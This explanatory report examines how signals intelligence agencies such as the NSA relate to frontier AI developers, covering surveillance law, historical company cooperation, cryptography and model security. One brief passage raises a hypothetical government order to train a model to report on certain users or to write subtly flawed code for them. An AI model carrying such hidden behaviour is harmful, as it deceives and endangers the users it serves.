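# Signals intelligence agencies and frontier AI

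## What are signals intelligence agencies, and why does frontier AI concern them?

Signals intelligence agencies are government bodies that gather intelligence by intercepting and analysing communications and other electronic signals. The best known are the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in Britain. They collect foreign phone calls, radio links and internet traffic, break the codes that protect them, and hack into computers to copy material they cannot intercept in transit. They also defend their own governments' systems against foreign agencies that do the same. For most of their history, the companies that mattered to them sold telephones, cables, computers and cipher machines, but the developers of the most capable AI models now matter to them too.

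### Two missions in one agency

American rules define signals intelligence broadly, to include communications intelligence, from messages between people; electronic intelligence, from emissions such as radar; and foreign instrumentation signals, such as the data a missile sends back during a test. Joshua Rudd, whom President Trump nominated to lead the NSA, pointed to this definition in his written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*.

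Much of what an agency intercepts is encrypted, meaning that only someone with the secret key can read it. Code-breakers look for a weakness in the mathematics of the encryption, in the software that applies it, or in the way people handle their keys. An agency can also avoid breaking the encryption by hacking the sender's phone, where the message is readable before it is encrypted. To get into the phone, the agency needs a software flaw, and the most valuable kind is a zero-day, which is unknown to those who could fix it.

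The defensive work draws on the same skills. The NSA describes it as preventing and eradicating threats to national security systems, with a focus on the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the armed forces. The agency's dual mission is thus to break into foreign systems and protect its own country's. These duties can conflict because countries share technology. An American official and a foreign one may carry the same phone and rely on the same encryption standard, so fixing a flaw to protect the American also stops the NSA from using that flaw to spy on the foreign official.

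The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, and its director also works under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence. The same officer commands US Cyber Command, the military organisation that fights in computer networks. Officials call this joint leadership the "dual hat", which is distinct from the dual mission. Rudd defended it as helping speed and coordination, but granted that separate leaders might let each organisation concentrate on its own job. The general who receives an AI developer's model therefore has uses for it in espionage, defence and attack.

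The director is also National Manager for National Security Systems, the government systems that carry classified information or that military and intelligence work depends on. In that role the director can issue binding directives to the bodies that run these systems, though Rudd told the senators that his own command in the Pacific had sought and received exceptions or extra time. The power covers only national security systems, so the director does not regulate private AI companies' networks. According to Rudd, private firms have the primary responsibility for securing their own systems.

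GCHQ has the same two duties, and its defensive arm is the National Cyber Security Centre. Britain and the United States share intelligence with Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the Five Eyes alliance, which grew out of British and American code-breaking in the Second World War. In June 2026 the heads of the five countries' cyber security agencies warned, in a statement that the NSA published, that AI "is rapidly transforming cyber risk".

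### What frontier AI offers them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of text, code and other data, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Customers of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI normally use the company's strongest models by sending requests over the internet, without receiving the weights. The company can refuse or record these requests, or close the customer's account. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model independently of the developer, without any of those checks. Developers also test unreleased models, which can be stronger than anything the public has. An agency that wants to know what AI will be able to do in six months therefore has to ask the developers or spy on them.

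The most ordinary use of AI is sorting large amounts of data. "Volume has always been a problem", David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in September 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. He expected AI to help analysts compare scattered pieces of information that now take days or weeks to evaluate. A model that translates and summarises would also help, because an agency always collects more foreign speech and text than its linguists can process. Imbordino was describing plans, so his remarks don't show what the NSA already runs. Rudd believed the agency had worked on AI for more than six decades, beginning with the search for patterns in encrypted data.

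Finding software flaws is useful for both halves of the mission. In 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at this that the company offered it only to selected organisations and governments, and OpenAI followed with a similar one, as Gizmodo reported. A defender can use such a model to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, while an agency can use the flaws it finds to break into foreign networks.

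Public-key encryption, which lets two strangers communicate privately over the internet, depends on the unproven mathematical assumption that certain operations are much easier to do than to undo. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* points out that quantum computers have already undermined this assumption once, in theory, and that they would break most public-key encryption now in use. Post-quantum cryptography, the newer standards built to resist quantum computers, rests on different mathematics, but its security is also unproven.

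AI has begun to test these assumptions faster than people did. In July 2026 an Anthropic system working with a human researcher found a shortcut in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST was considering for post-quantum use. CyberScoop reported that the shortcut halved the scheme's effective key strength, so keys would have to double in size to give the same protection. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also found weaknesses in reduced versions of AES, a very widely used cipher, but compromised no system in use.

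In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Three days earlier, the NSA had advised operators of national security systems to move to those standards faster. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's release at length. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key encryption.

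This also makes AI developers attractive targets for theft. On 8 December, the NSA stated that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency gave no examples with that statement, but the claim is probably true, given the value of model weights and unpublished findings to a rival service.

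### Customer, protector, examiner, intruder

An agency can stand in four relations to an AI developer, and it can hold several of them at once.

As a customer of AI companies, the NSA wants the newest models quickly and with few restrictions on use. Rudd promised the senators that he would work with the companies to get the latest models to the military at the pace of the commercial market. The NSA also protects these companies by telling them what it knows about foreign hackers and helping to keep the hackers out. Rudd understood that the agency already shared threat information with AI companies, and he promised to keep sharing it where it was unclassified.

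A signals intelligence agency acting as an examiner tests what a model can do, especially whether it can hack, before others get access to it. Under Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, the NSA has a leading role in a voluntary testing programme. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part.

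An agency acts as an intruder when it takes what a developer has not agreed to give. The obvious intruder for an American company is a Chinese or Russian service, and for a Chinese company it is presumably the NSA, since the US government wants intelligence on foreign AI capability. Executive Order 14086 bars US agencies from stealing foreign trade secrets to give American firms a commercial advantage, but it leaves room for spying on a foreign laboratory for national security reasons. An agency may also want to intrude on a company in its own country if the company holds foreigners' conversations or its product runs on a foreign target's computer.

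The encryption findings of late 2026 show how these roles conflict. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters article in Geo News, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and that the agency was considering a rule giving it a first look at any significant code-breaking result. A protector has good reason to ask for this, because everybody would be less safe if China stole a half-finished attack on the world's encryption. But the NSA is also the country's chief code-breaker, and a code-breaker most wants early, exclusive knowledge of a weakness. The agency did warn the public, which is evidence of a protective motive. Still, the request to pause fits either motive, and the companies cannot easily tell which one they are serving.

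### The NSA's AI Security Center

The NSA has an office for protecting AI, the AI Security Center. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's outgoing director, announced it in September 2023, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). It followed an internal study that had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to the press report reproduced in *NSA AI Security Center*. The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* reports that the center combined AI security work the agency had been doing in several places, and that Nakasone expected it to cooperate with industry, universities, national laboratories and some foreign partners. His successor, General Timothy Haugh, saw its value in protecting developers' intellectual property and in defending models so that "they're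 being used properly", the U.S. Air Force reported.

Congress has since written the center into law. In a question to Rudd, Senator Mark Warner listed its duties as developing guidance on security threats to AI systems, issuing guidance on defending AI technology from theft by hostile states, and promoting secure use of AI across national security systems. The director may add others. These duties are mostly advisory, and Warner mentioned no rule requiring developers to follow the center's guidance on theft.

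*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the center is now called the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at nearly everything. In the NSA's recent publications, "SI" means ordinary AI, and the term doesn't imply any finding about how capable the models are.

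The NSA's AI Security Center is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the agency's office for work with private companies. It says its task is to protect AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". A model can learn the wrong thing if someone tampers with its training data, do the wrong thing if an attack makes it misbehave, and reveal the wrong thing if it leaks secrets it holds. A typical product is the guidance that the NSA released in May 2026 on the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The center's stated purpose is the safe use of AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. It helps frontier developers in their own right through partnerships, which either side can presumably end.

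### How far to trust the evidence

Orders, statutes and published directives, such as Executive Order 14409 and the presidential memorandum NSPM-11, are the strongest evidence of what an agency may or must do, but much weaker evidence of what it actually does. The government can also keep its interpretation of a law secret. When Senator Ron Wyden asked Rudd whether he would support releasing any legal interpretation that conflicts with the public's understanding, Rudd praised transparency in general terms and made no specific promise.

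Official statements need to be read narrowly. On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The statement therefore does not refute the report of a pause, although it sounds like a denial.

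Court records are stronger evidence than press statements, because lawyers who mislead a judge risk punishment. But the court that supervises much American surveillance sits in secret, usually hears only the government's side, and publishes its opinions with passages blacked out. Declassified files are also good evidence, because officials wrote them for colleagues and had less need to impress the public. But they tend to arrive decades late, and the agency chooses which ones to release. They can establish what the NSA did to a cipher-machine maker in the 1950s, but readers can only infer from that history, however reasonably, what it does to an AI company today.

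Leaked documents, such as those the NSA contractor Edward Snowden gave to journalists in 2013, are not selected by the agency and are often recent. But the leaker and the journalists choose what to release, and someone writing an internal slide may exaggerate a programme to get colleagues to admire or fund it.

Anonymous reporting is the least certain kind of evidence, but it is often the only kind available for events of the past few months. Its reliability depends on how many people spoke, how they knew, and whether they spoke independently. Several outlets reported the cryptography pause within a week, which makes it more credible, though the same few people may have talked to all of them. The accounts also differ. Reuters' sources described a pause at all three companies, while VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the administration had asked for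 one and that it was unclear whether all had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI have since confirmed part of the reporting, saying on the record that they restricted access to their findings and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. Their joint statement contains nothing about a pause. VandeHei also makes the larger claim that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, but cites no source, not even an anonymous one, and gives no model names or dates. This may well be true, but other reporters still need to check it.

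## How have agencies obtained data from companies, and do the same powers reach AI developers?

Signals intelligence agencies have obtained companies' data by asking for it, by ordering companies to hand it over, and by taking it secretly. The United States has a well-documented case of each. All three matter for AI because people now type into chatbots a lot of what they once put into emails and search engines.

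### Asking: Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave American military intelligence access to international telegrams. When the war ended in August 1945, the Army wanted to keep reading foreign governments' messages, most of which still passed through three American companies. It sent two representatives to New York to ask the companies for the messages. The fullest account of what followed is the Senate Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), which draws on the Army's own letters.

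ITT refused outright. Western Union agreed to take part unless the Attorney General ruled the plan illegal. Army representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse, and ITT's president agreed on the same condition as Western Union. RCA was also willing, but wanted to hear from the Attorney General first.

The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part in SHAMROCK. The Communications Act of 1934 barred telegraph companies from divulging the messages they carried, and nobody obtained a warrant. Instead, the companies received verbal assurances. In December 1947 James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, told ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. His office tried to have the law changed in 1948, then let the bill drop to avoid an open debate in the Senate. Forrestal's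 successor repeated the assurances in 1949, and the committee found no evidence that the companies ever asked again. The program continued on the basis of those assurances until May 1975.

RCA Global and ITT World Communications gave nearly all their international traffic to the NSA and its predecessors, while Western Union International supplied only certain foreign messages. Together, the three companies handed over millions of telegrams. In the programme's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 a month.

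The programme also changed in a way that the companies had not agreed to. At first, people sorted the telegrams by hand, and there were probably too many to select by content. RCA then moved to magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could search RCA's traffic by computer, using watch lists that came to include American anti-war and civil rights activists. According to the Church Committee, the NSA never told the companies about this, and no company official could recall asking. In February 1968 a vice president of Western Union International found the NSA's microfilm machine in the company's transmission room. The courier who collected the film told the company that he was from the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. The company continued to take part until 1972.

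AI makes this problem worse. A company that lets an agency copy its data judges the risk by what the agency can do with the data at the time, but a model that reads and summarises could later extract far more from the same copy.

Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up a secret court to approve surveillance inside the United States. Informal cooperation resumed after the attacks of September 2001, when telephone companies helped the NSA intercept communications without that court's orders. Customers sued, and in 2008 Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity, which was firmer protection than Forrestal could promise the telegraph companies.

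### Ordering: PRISM and upstream collection

The same 2008 law created Section 702, under which the government can compel American companies to hand over communications of foreigners abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) sets out most of the procedure:

1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification. It contains rules for choosing targets, for limiting what agencies keep about Americans, and for searching the results.
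2. The surveillance court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The judges approve the programme as a whole and do not see each target.
3. The government serves a directive on an "electronic communication service provider". The directive orders the company to help and to keep its help secret, and the law protects the company from lawsuits for obeying.
4. An NSA analyst picks a target who is not American and whom the analyst reasonably believes to be abroad, then enters a "selector", such as the target's email address or phone number.
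5. The company hands over the communications. It can challenge the directive before the court, but if it loses and still refuses, the court can hold it in contempt.

The agency does not have to suspect its targets of any crime. It only has to expect to learn foreign intelligence from them. The government estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agency also collects messages that Americans send to targets, and the FBI and other agencies can search for those messages without a warrant.

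PRISM is the part of this collection that goes through internet companies. The government sends a company a selector that identifies an account, and the company sends back the account's messages. In upstream collection, the telecommunications companies that run the internet's main cables pick out a target's messages in transit. In a 2011 opinion that the government later declassified, the surveillance court put the total at more than 250 million internet communications a year, about nine-tenths of them from PRISM.

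The public learned of PRISM in June 2013 from an NSA slide deck that Edward Snowden leaked. It listed nine companies, starting with Microsoft in 2007 and ending with Apple in 2012, and described collection "directly from the servers". The companies denied giving the NSA direct access, and a government oversight board later described the narrower process above. The slide was genuine, but its description of how the system worked was imprecise.

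Yahoo, which was on that list, had fought the government in court, though many readers took it for a willing partner. In 2007 it received directives under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that preceded Section 702, and refused to comply, arguing that warrantless collection violated its customers' constitutional rights. On 25 April 2008 the surveillance court ruled the directives lawful and ordered Yahoo to obey, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Yahoo appealed and asked to delay compliance until the appeal was decided, but the court refused, so the company began complying under threat of contempt, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B* recounts. Ron Bell, Yahoo's general counsel, later disclosed that the government had threatened fines of $250,000 a day. The government had proposed doubling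 the fine every week, which would have brought the total to about $26 million after four weeks.

Yahoo lost its appeal on 22 August 2008. The appeal judges accepted that the company could argue on its customers' behalf, but ruled that this kind of surveillance did not require a warrant. Yahoo could not tell its customers any of this. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review (2014) unsealed the declassified record only on 11 September 2014. An AI company could be challenging a directive today, and outsiders would have no way to know.

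### Taking: MUSCULAR

In October 2013 Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani reported in the Washington Post, again from Snowden's documents, that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data from the private cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres. The operation was called MUSCULAR. Both companies stored users' data in several countries and constantly copied it between sites. They encrypted the connections between users and their servers, but much of their internal traffic was unencrypted. The agencies tapped this traffic outside the United States, with the help of a telecommunications company that the documents did not name.

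An NSA report dated 9 January 2013 counted 181,280,466 new records in the previous 30 days, ranging from metadata, such as who emailed whom and when, to text, audio and video. The figure is a poor guide to how many people the operation affected, because it counts records rather than people, and a record isn't necessarily even an email. NSA analysts complained that Yahoo's bulk transfers of old mail made up about a quarter of the daily volume and contained little of intelligence value.

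The NSA could already obtain any foreign target's Google or Yahoo account through PRISM. MUSCULAR gave it traffic in bulk, without naming accounts to the companies or getting the surveillance court's approval, because collection abroad that does not target Americans falls largely under a presidential order, Executive Order 12333. The NSA did not deny tapping the cables, but it denied using that order to avoid FISA or collecting vast quantities of Americans' data this way.

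Google had begun encrypting these links earlier in 2013, after Snowden's first disclosures, and now sped up the work. Yahoo promised in November to encrypt all traffic between its data centres and did so by the following spring. Microsoft announced similar plans. Encrypting the links was probably the companies' most effective response to Snowden, because it blocked a method of collection without anyone having to win in court.

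AI developers also move data between many sites, and they have adopted the same practice. But encrypting a cable protects a conversation only while it is moving. A chatbot company's computers normally have to decrypt a prompt before the model can answer it, so the company holds readable text that a directive can require it to hand over. A messaging service with end-to-end encryption, where only the two users hold the keys, has no readable messages to hand over.

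### What became of Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. House leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal and then the 18-month one that President Trump wanted, so Congress extended the law to 30 April, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Congress then extended it again to 12 June, with the House voting 261 to 111 in favour, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). Meanwhile, Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official loyal to him, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Democratic support for renewal then collapsed, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026), and the law lapsed on 12 June.

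Collection continued after Section 702 expired. The surveillance court had approved new one-year certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a think tank that wants the law reformed. The 2008 statute keeps existing orders and directives in force until they run out, along with the companies' legal protection and the court's power to punish refusal. The Congressional Research Service points to a precedent for this in the 2008 case that Yahoo lost, when the court held that it could enforce a directive even though the Protect America Act had expired.

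The rule clearly covers companies that had a directive by 12 June. It is less clear whether it covers a company that receives its first directive after that date, as a young AI firm might. Such a company could argue that Congress preserved existing directives but not the power to issue new ones. The government would presumably reply that the surviving certification includes that power. No public ruling settles the question.

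If Congress does nothing before 17 March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The government wants to avoid this, and says that more than 60 percent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. In November the Attorney General and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected to that and asked for agencies to need a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes that the warrant requirement would protect only Americans, so it would not help a chatbot user in Berlin or Tokyo.

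### Does it cover chatbots, model hosts and data centres?

Whether a directive can reach an AI company depends on how the law defines "electronic communication service provider". Part of the definition comes from the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers services that let people send or receive electronic communications and services that store or process data for the public. Pervaiz (2026) points out in *The Stored Communications Act at 40* that those terms still shape Section 702.

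The 1986 law probably covers chatbots. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) notes that courts have for more than 20 years treated what passes between a person and a website as an electronic communication, even though there's only a computer at the other end. She concludes that prompts and responses are the contents of communications and that AI companies are covered providers. Lawyers on a panel published in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots likely qualify. The government seems to think so too, because a Homeland Security agent cited the law when seeking a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though Pfefferkorn grants that the agent may have reused a template for email warrants.

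Her argument is meant to protect users, because the 1986 law requires police to get a warrant for message contents. But it could also expose foreigners abroad to surveillance under Section 702. If OpenAI is a provider under the 1986 definitions, it is also a provider under Section 702, and would have been one before Congress widened that section's definition in 2024.

That widening began with a 2022 ruling in which the surveillance court sided with an unidentified company that had objected to a directive. NCJA's *Privacy Advocates Dispute Data Center Provision in Wiretap Bill* cites unnamed sources who said that the case concerned a data centre, and that the judges excluded it because it did not itself let users send or receive messages. The government asked Congress to reverse the result. An early draft of the bill covered any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores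 communications, and ZwillGen, a law firm, warned that it could reach landlords, shared offices and hotels. The version that passed in April 2024 kept the broad wording but exempted hotels, homes, restaurants and community facilities.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote in the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024) that Congress meant the new definition to cover only the type of company in the court case, and that the number of such companies was "extremely small". The Justice Department promised to give Congress a classified list of them and to report every six months on how it used the definition. The Brennan Center replied that the administration had deliberately drafted the text broadly to hide which type of company it meant. The committee later tried to write a narrower definition into law, but Congress passed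 that year's defence bill without it.

Both sides' accounts suggest that the change covers a data centre that serves AI customers, since data centres seem to be what it was for. A model host, meaning a company that runs other firms' models or rents out the machines they run on, is a harder case. It plainly has access to equipment that stores communications, so the text covers it. The committee's statement of intent might exclude it, but that statement doesn't bind a court as the text does, and the ruling that defines the intended category is secret.

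Public figures cannot show whether agencies use this power on AI companies, because the government lets companies report national security demands only in wide ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic between 0 and 99 for all of 2024, so either company could have received none. Ordinary legal demands are easier to track. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 75 requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2025 and 146 in the first half of 2026, which are very small numbers for a service with hundreds of millions of users. By contrast, one Section 702 directive can cover many targets, so even an exact count of directives would not show how many people were affected.

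### Demands for weights, or for changes to a model

The law is much less clear when an agency wants the model itself, or wants the developer to alter it, than when it wants users' data.

Section 702 lets the government acquire communications by targeting people abroad. A model's weights are not a foreigner's communications, so the government probably could not use a Section 702 directive to demand them. The closest precedent is probably the case of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service that Snowden used. In 2013 the FBI wanted information about one customer and demanded the private key that protected every customer's traffic. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted and was fined, then gave up the key and closed the service. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding against him in 2014, mainly because he had not raised his arguments properly in the lower court. It did not decide whether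 the government may seize a company's most valuable secret to get information about one user. An agency that wanted a developer's weights would more likely buy access or try to use emergency economic powers such as the Defense Production Act, which no court has applied to weights.

Agencies have a stronger basis for demanding that a company change a model. Section 702 directives require companies to give the "assistance necessary" for collection, and nobody outside government knows how much that covers. In 2016 Reuters, citing unnamed former employees, reported that Yahoo had built software the previous year to scan all its customers' incoming email for US intelligence. The New York Times, also citing unnamed sources, attributed this to a surveillance court order and said Yahoo had adapted a filter for spam and child abuse images. Yahoo called the Reuters story misleading. If the reports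 are right, a secret order has already made a company modify a working system to search all its customers' incoming email for something an agency wanted. AI companies run classifiers over conversations to catch misuse, and adding another category would be technically easy.

In the best-known public fight, the FBI obtained an order in 2016 for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, arguing that the government could not force its engineers to weaken its own product. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, leaving the question unresolved. Apple's objection would apply more strongly to an order to train a model to report on certain users or to write subtly flawed code for them.

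The government has also used powers unrelated to surveillance. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut both off for every customer to be sure of complying. The order restricted who could use the models but did not demand their weights or alter their behaviour. Anthropic's response still shows how quickly a large developer can act on an official letter that cites national security.

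### Did companies comply or resist?

One reading of this history is that companies mostly comply. Three telegraph companies took part in SHAMROCK for decades against their lawyers' advice, and said afterwards that they had acted out of patriotism. Of the nine internet companies on the PRISM slide, only Yahoo is known to have challenged the government's directives in court in those years, and it complied within weeks of losing. On this reading, an AI developer will comply too, particularly if it wants government contracts.

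The other reading is that exposure changed companies' behaviour. After 2013 they encrypted their internal links, published counts of government demands and fought for permission to publish more. Apple publicly refused an order. The unidentified company from 2022 was the first known to go to the secret court and win.

Both readings fit the facts, and the second is only partly good news for users. Companies resisted most when customers were watching or when engineers could fix the problem on their own. They have rarely beaten a lawful secret order, and when one company did, Congress changed the law within two years. The record also underrepresents refusals, because a company that quietly turns down an informal request leaves little trace.

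The most reliable defence has been not to hold the data. Pfefferkorn notes that once Google began complying with "geofence" warrants, which demand a list of every phone near a crime scene, these grew to over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location history so that it could no longer answer them. An AI company could likewise delete conversations quickly, but it would give up more than Google did, because a chatbot is more useful when it remembers its users.

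## How have agencies influenced what technology is published, standardised and sold?

Agencies have long tried to influence how good other people's encryption is, because an intercepted message is of little use if they cannot read it. Cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, is the closest precedent for AI among civilian sciences that an agency wanted to steer. Governments did nearly all the serious work in cryptography until the 1970s, when universities and companies took it up. American agencies tried to keep some control by secretly owning a supplier, advising on standards, pressuring researchers, restricting exports and paying vendors, with very different results.

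### Secret ownership: Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, owned it without its customers' knowledge. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) describes the operation using a classified CIA history and a parallel German one. Officials in both countries did not dispute that the documents were genuine, but the CIA's historians had good reason to present the operation as a triumph.

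The arrangement grew out of a friendship between Boris Hagelin, the company's founder, and William Friedman, the leading American code-breaker, who had known each other since the 1930s. Over dinner in Washington in 1951, Hagelin agreed to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved and to sell weaker ones to everybody else. Friedman thought that asking him to rig the machines would be going too far. In the mid-1960s, however, Hagelin needed outside help to move from mechanical gears to electronics. An NSA analyst had noticed that a circuit could produce characters that looked random but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. In 1967 Crypto released a machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed.

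When Boris Hagelin, the owner of the Swiss cipher machine maker Crypto AG, was nearing 80, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company from him for about $5.75 million through shell companies in Liechtenstein. Crypto then made secure machines for friendly governments and machines with encryption the agencies could break for the rest. At times in the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded had been encrypted on Crypto machines. The CIA and the BND split the company's profits.

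The Soviet Union and China were suspicious of Crypto AG's Western ties and never bought from it. Iran grew suspicious after 1986, when President Reagan publicly described messages between Tripoli and the Libyan embassy in East Berlin, and in 1992 it arrested a Crypto salesman who didn't know the machines were rigged. The BND decided the risk was too great and sold its share to the CIA, which continued the operation until 2018. By then ordinary phones had strong encryption, and few governments needed Crypto's machines.

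Probably nothing else the agencies tried produced nearly as much intelligence per dollar. Much of the harm fell on people who had not agreed to it, including hundreds of employees who had unknowingly cheated their customers. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the country's intelligence service had known about the operation since 1993 and had benefited from it, while the Swiss government learned of it only in late 2019, SecurityWeek reported.

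### Advice on standards: the Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, asked industry for a cipher to protect unclassified data. IBM offered one, the NSA evaluated it, and in 1977 the government adopted the result as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Outsiders were suspicious of two of its features.

According to a declassified NSA history, quoted in an encyclopedia article that SolarSPELL hosts, the agency tried to get IBM to cut the key of what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. An attacker can always try every key, and each bit removed halves the work. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, 256 times fewer than a 64-bit key. The Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a machine costing $20 million could find a DES key in about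 a day. Few organisations other than the NSA would have built such a machine.

The other feature was a set of internal tables, called S-boxes, that scramble the data. The tables changed during development, and IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen them. Many people suspected a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets anyone who knows about it bypass a system's protection.

The tables turned out to make DES stronger. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks how the differences pass through the cipher. Randomly chosen tables would have left DES much weaker against this attack. With the actual tables, the attack needs more than 10<sup>15</sup> bytes (about a million gigabytes) of text chosen by the attacker, so it was hardly practical. Coppersmith, who had been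 on IBM's team, confirmed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team had built in the protection from the start. IBM had discovered the technique in the 1970s and kept quiet about it at the NSA's request.

It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the NSA. According to the history quoted above, the agency worked closely with IBM on the tables. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* of 1978 described the NSA's help with the tables as indirect, but found that the agency had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough. The summary followed a classified study of whether the NSA had interfered improperly.

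The combination suited both halves of the NSA's mission. DES resisted the mathematical attacks that a foreign researcher might discover, but could be broken with enough computing power, where the NSA led. This worked for about 20 years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days. The damage to trust was limited, because anybody could see how short the key was, and careful users could run DES three times with different keys. Still, when NIST chose a successor it held an open international competition, and a Belgian design won.

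### Restraint of research

The NSA had less success with academics. Most of what follows comes from Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), an account written for a National Academies panel.

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers planned a symposium with several important papers on encryption. Joseph Meyer, a member of the institute, wrote to warn that presenting them might break the law on arms exports. Meyer worked for the NSA, but his letter gave only his home address. The institute went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal support. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

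A 1951 US law lets the Patent Office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if a defence agency thinks disclosure would harm national security. In 1978 George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, received such a secrecy order for an encryption device. It gave no justification, end date or route of appeal, and he faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disobeyed it. Three engineers in Seattle received an order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both cases caused an outcry, and the government lifted Davida's order that June and the engineers' that October.

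Inman then tried persuasion. In January 1979 he gave a public speech, rare for an NSA director, warning that open work on cryptography could damage national security. In 1980 he wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American university research, about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA encryption. The NSA thought publishing the likely results would do serious harm, and proposed that the two men discuss funding with the agency instead. Landau noted in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the dispute reached the front page of the New York Times.

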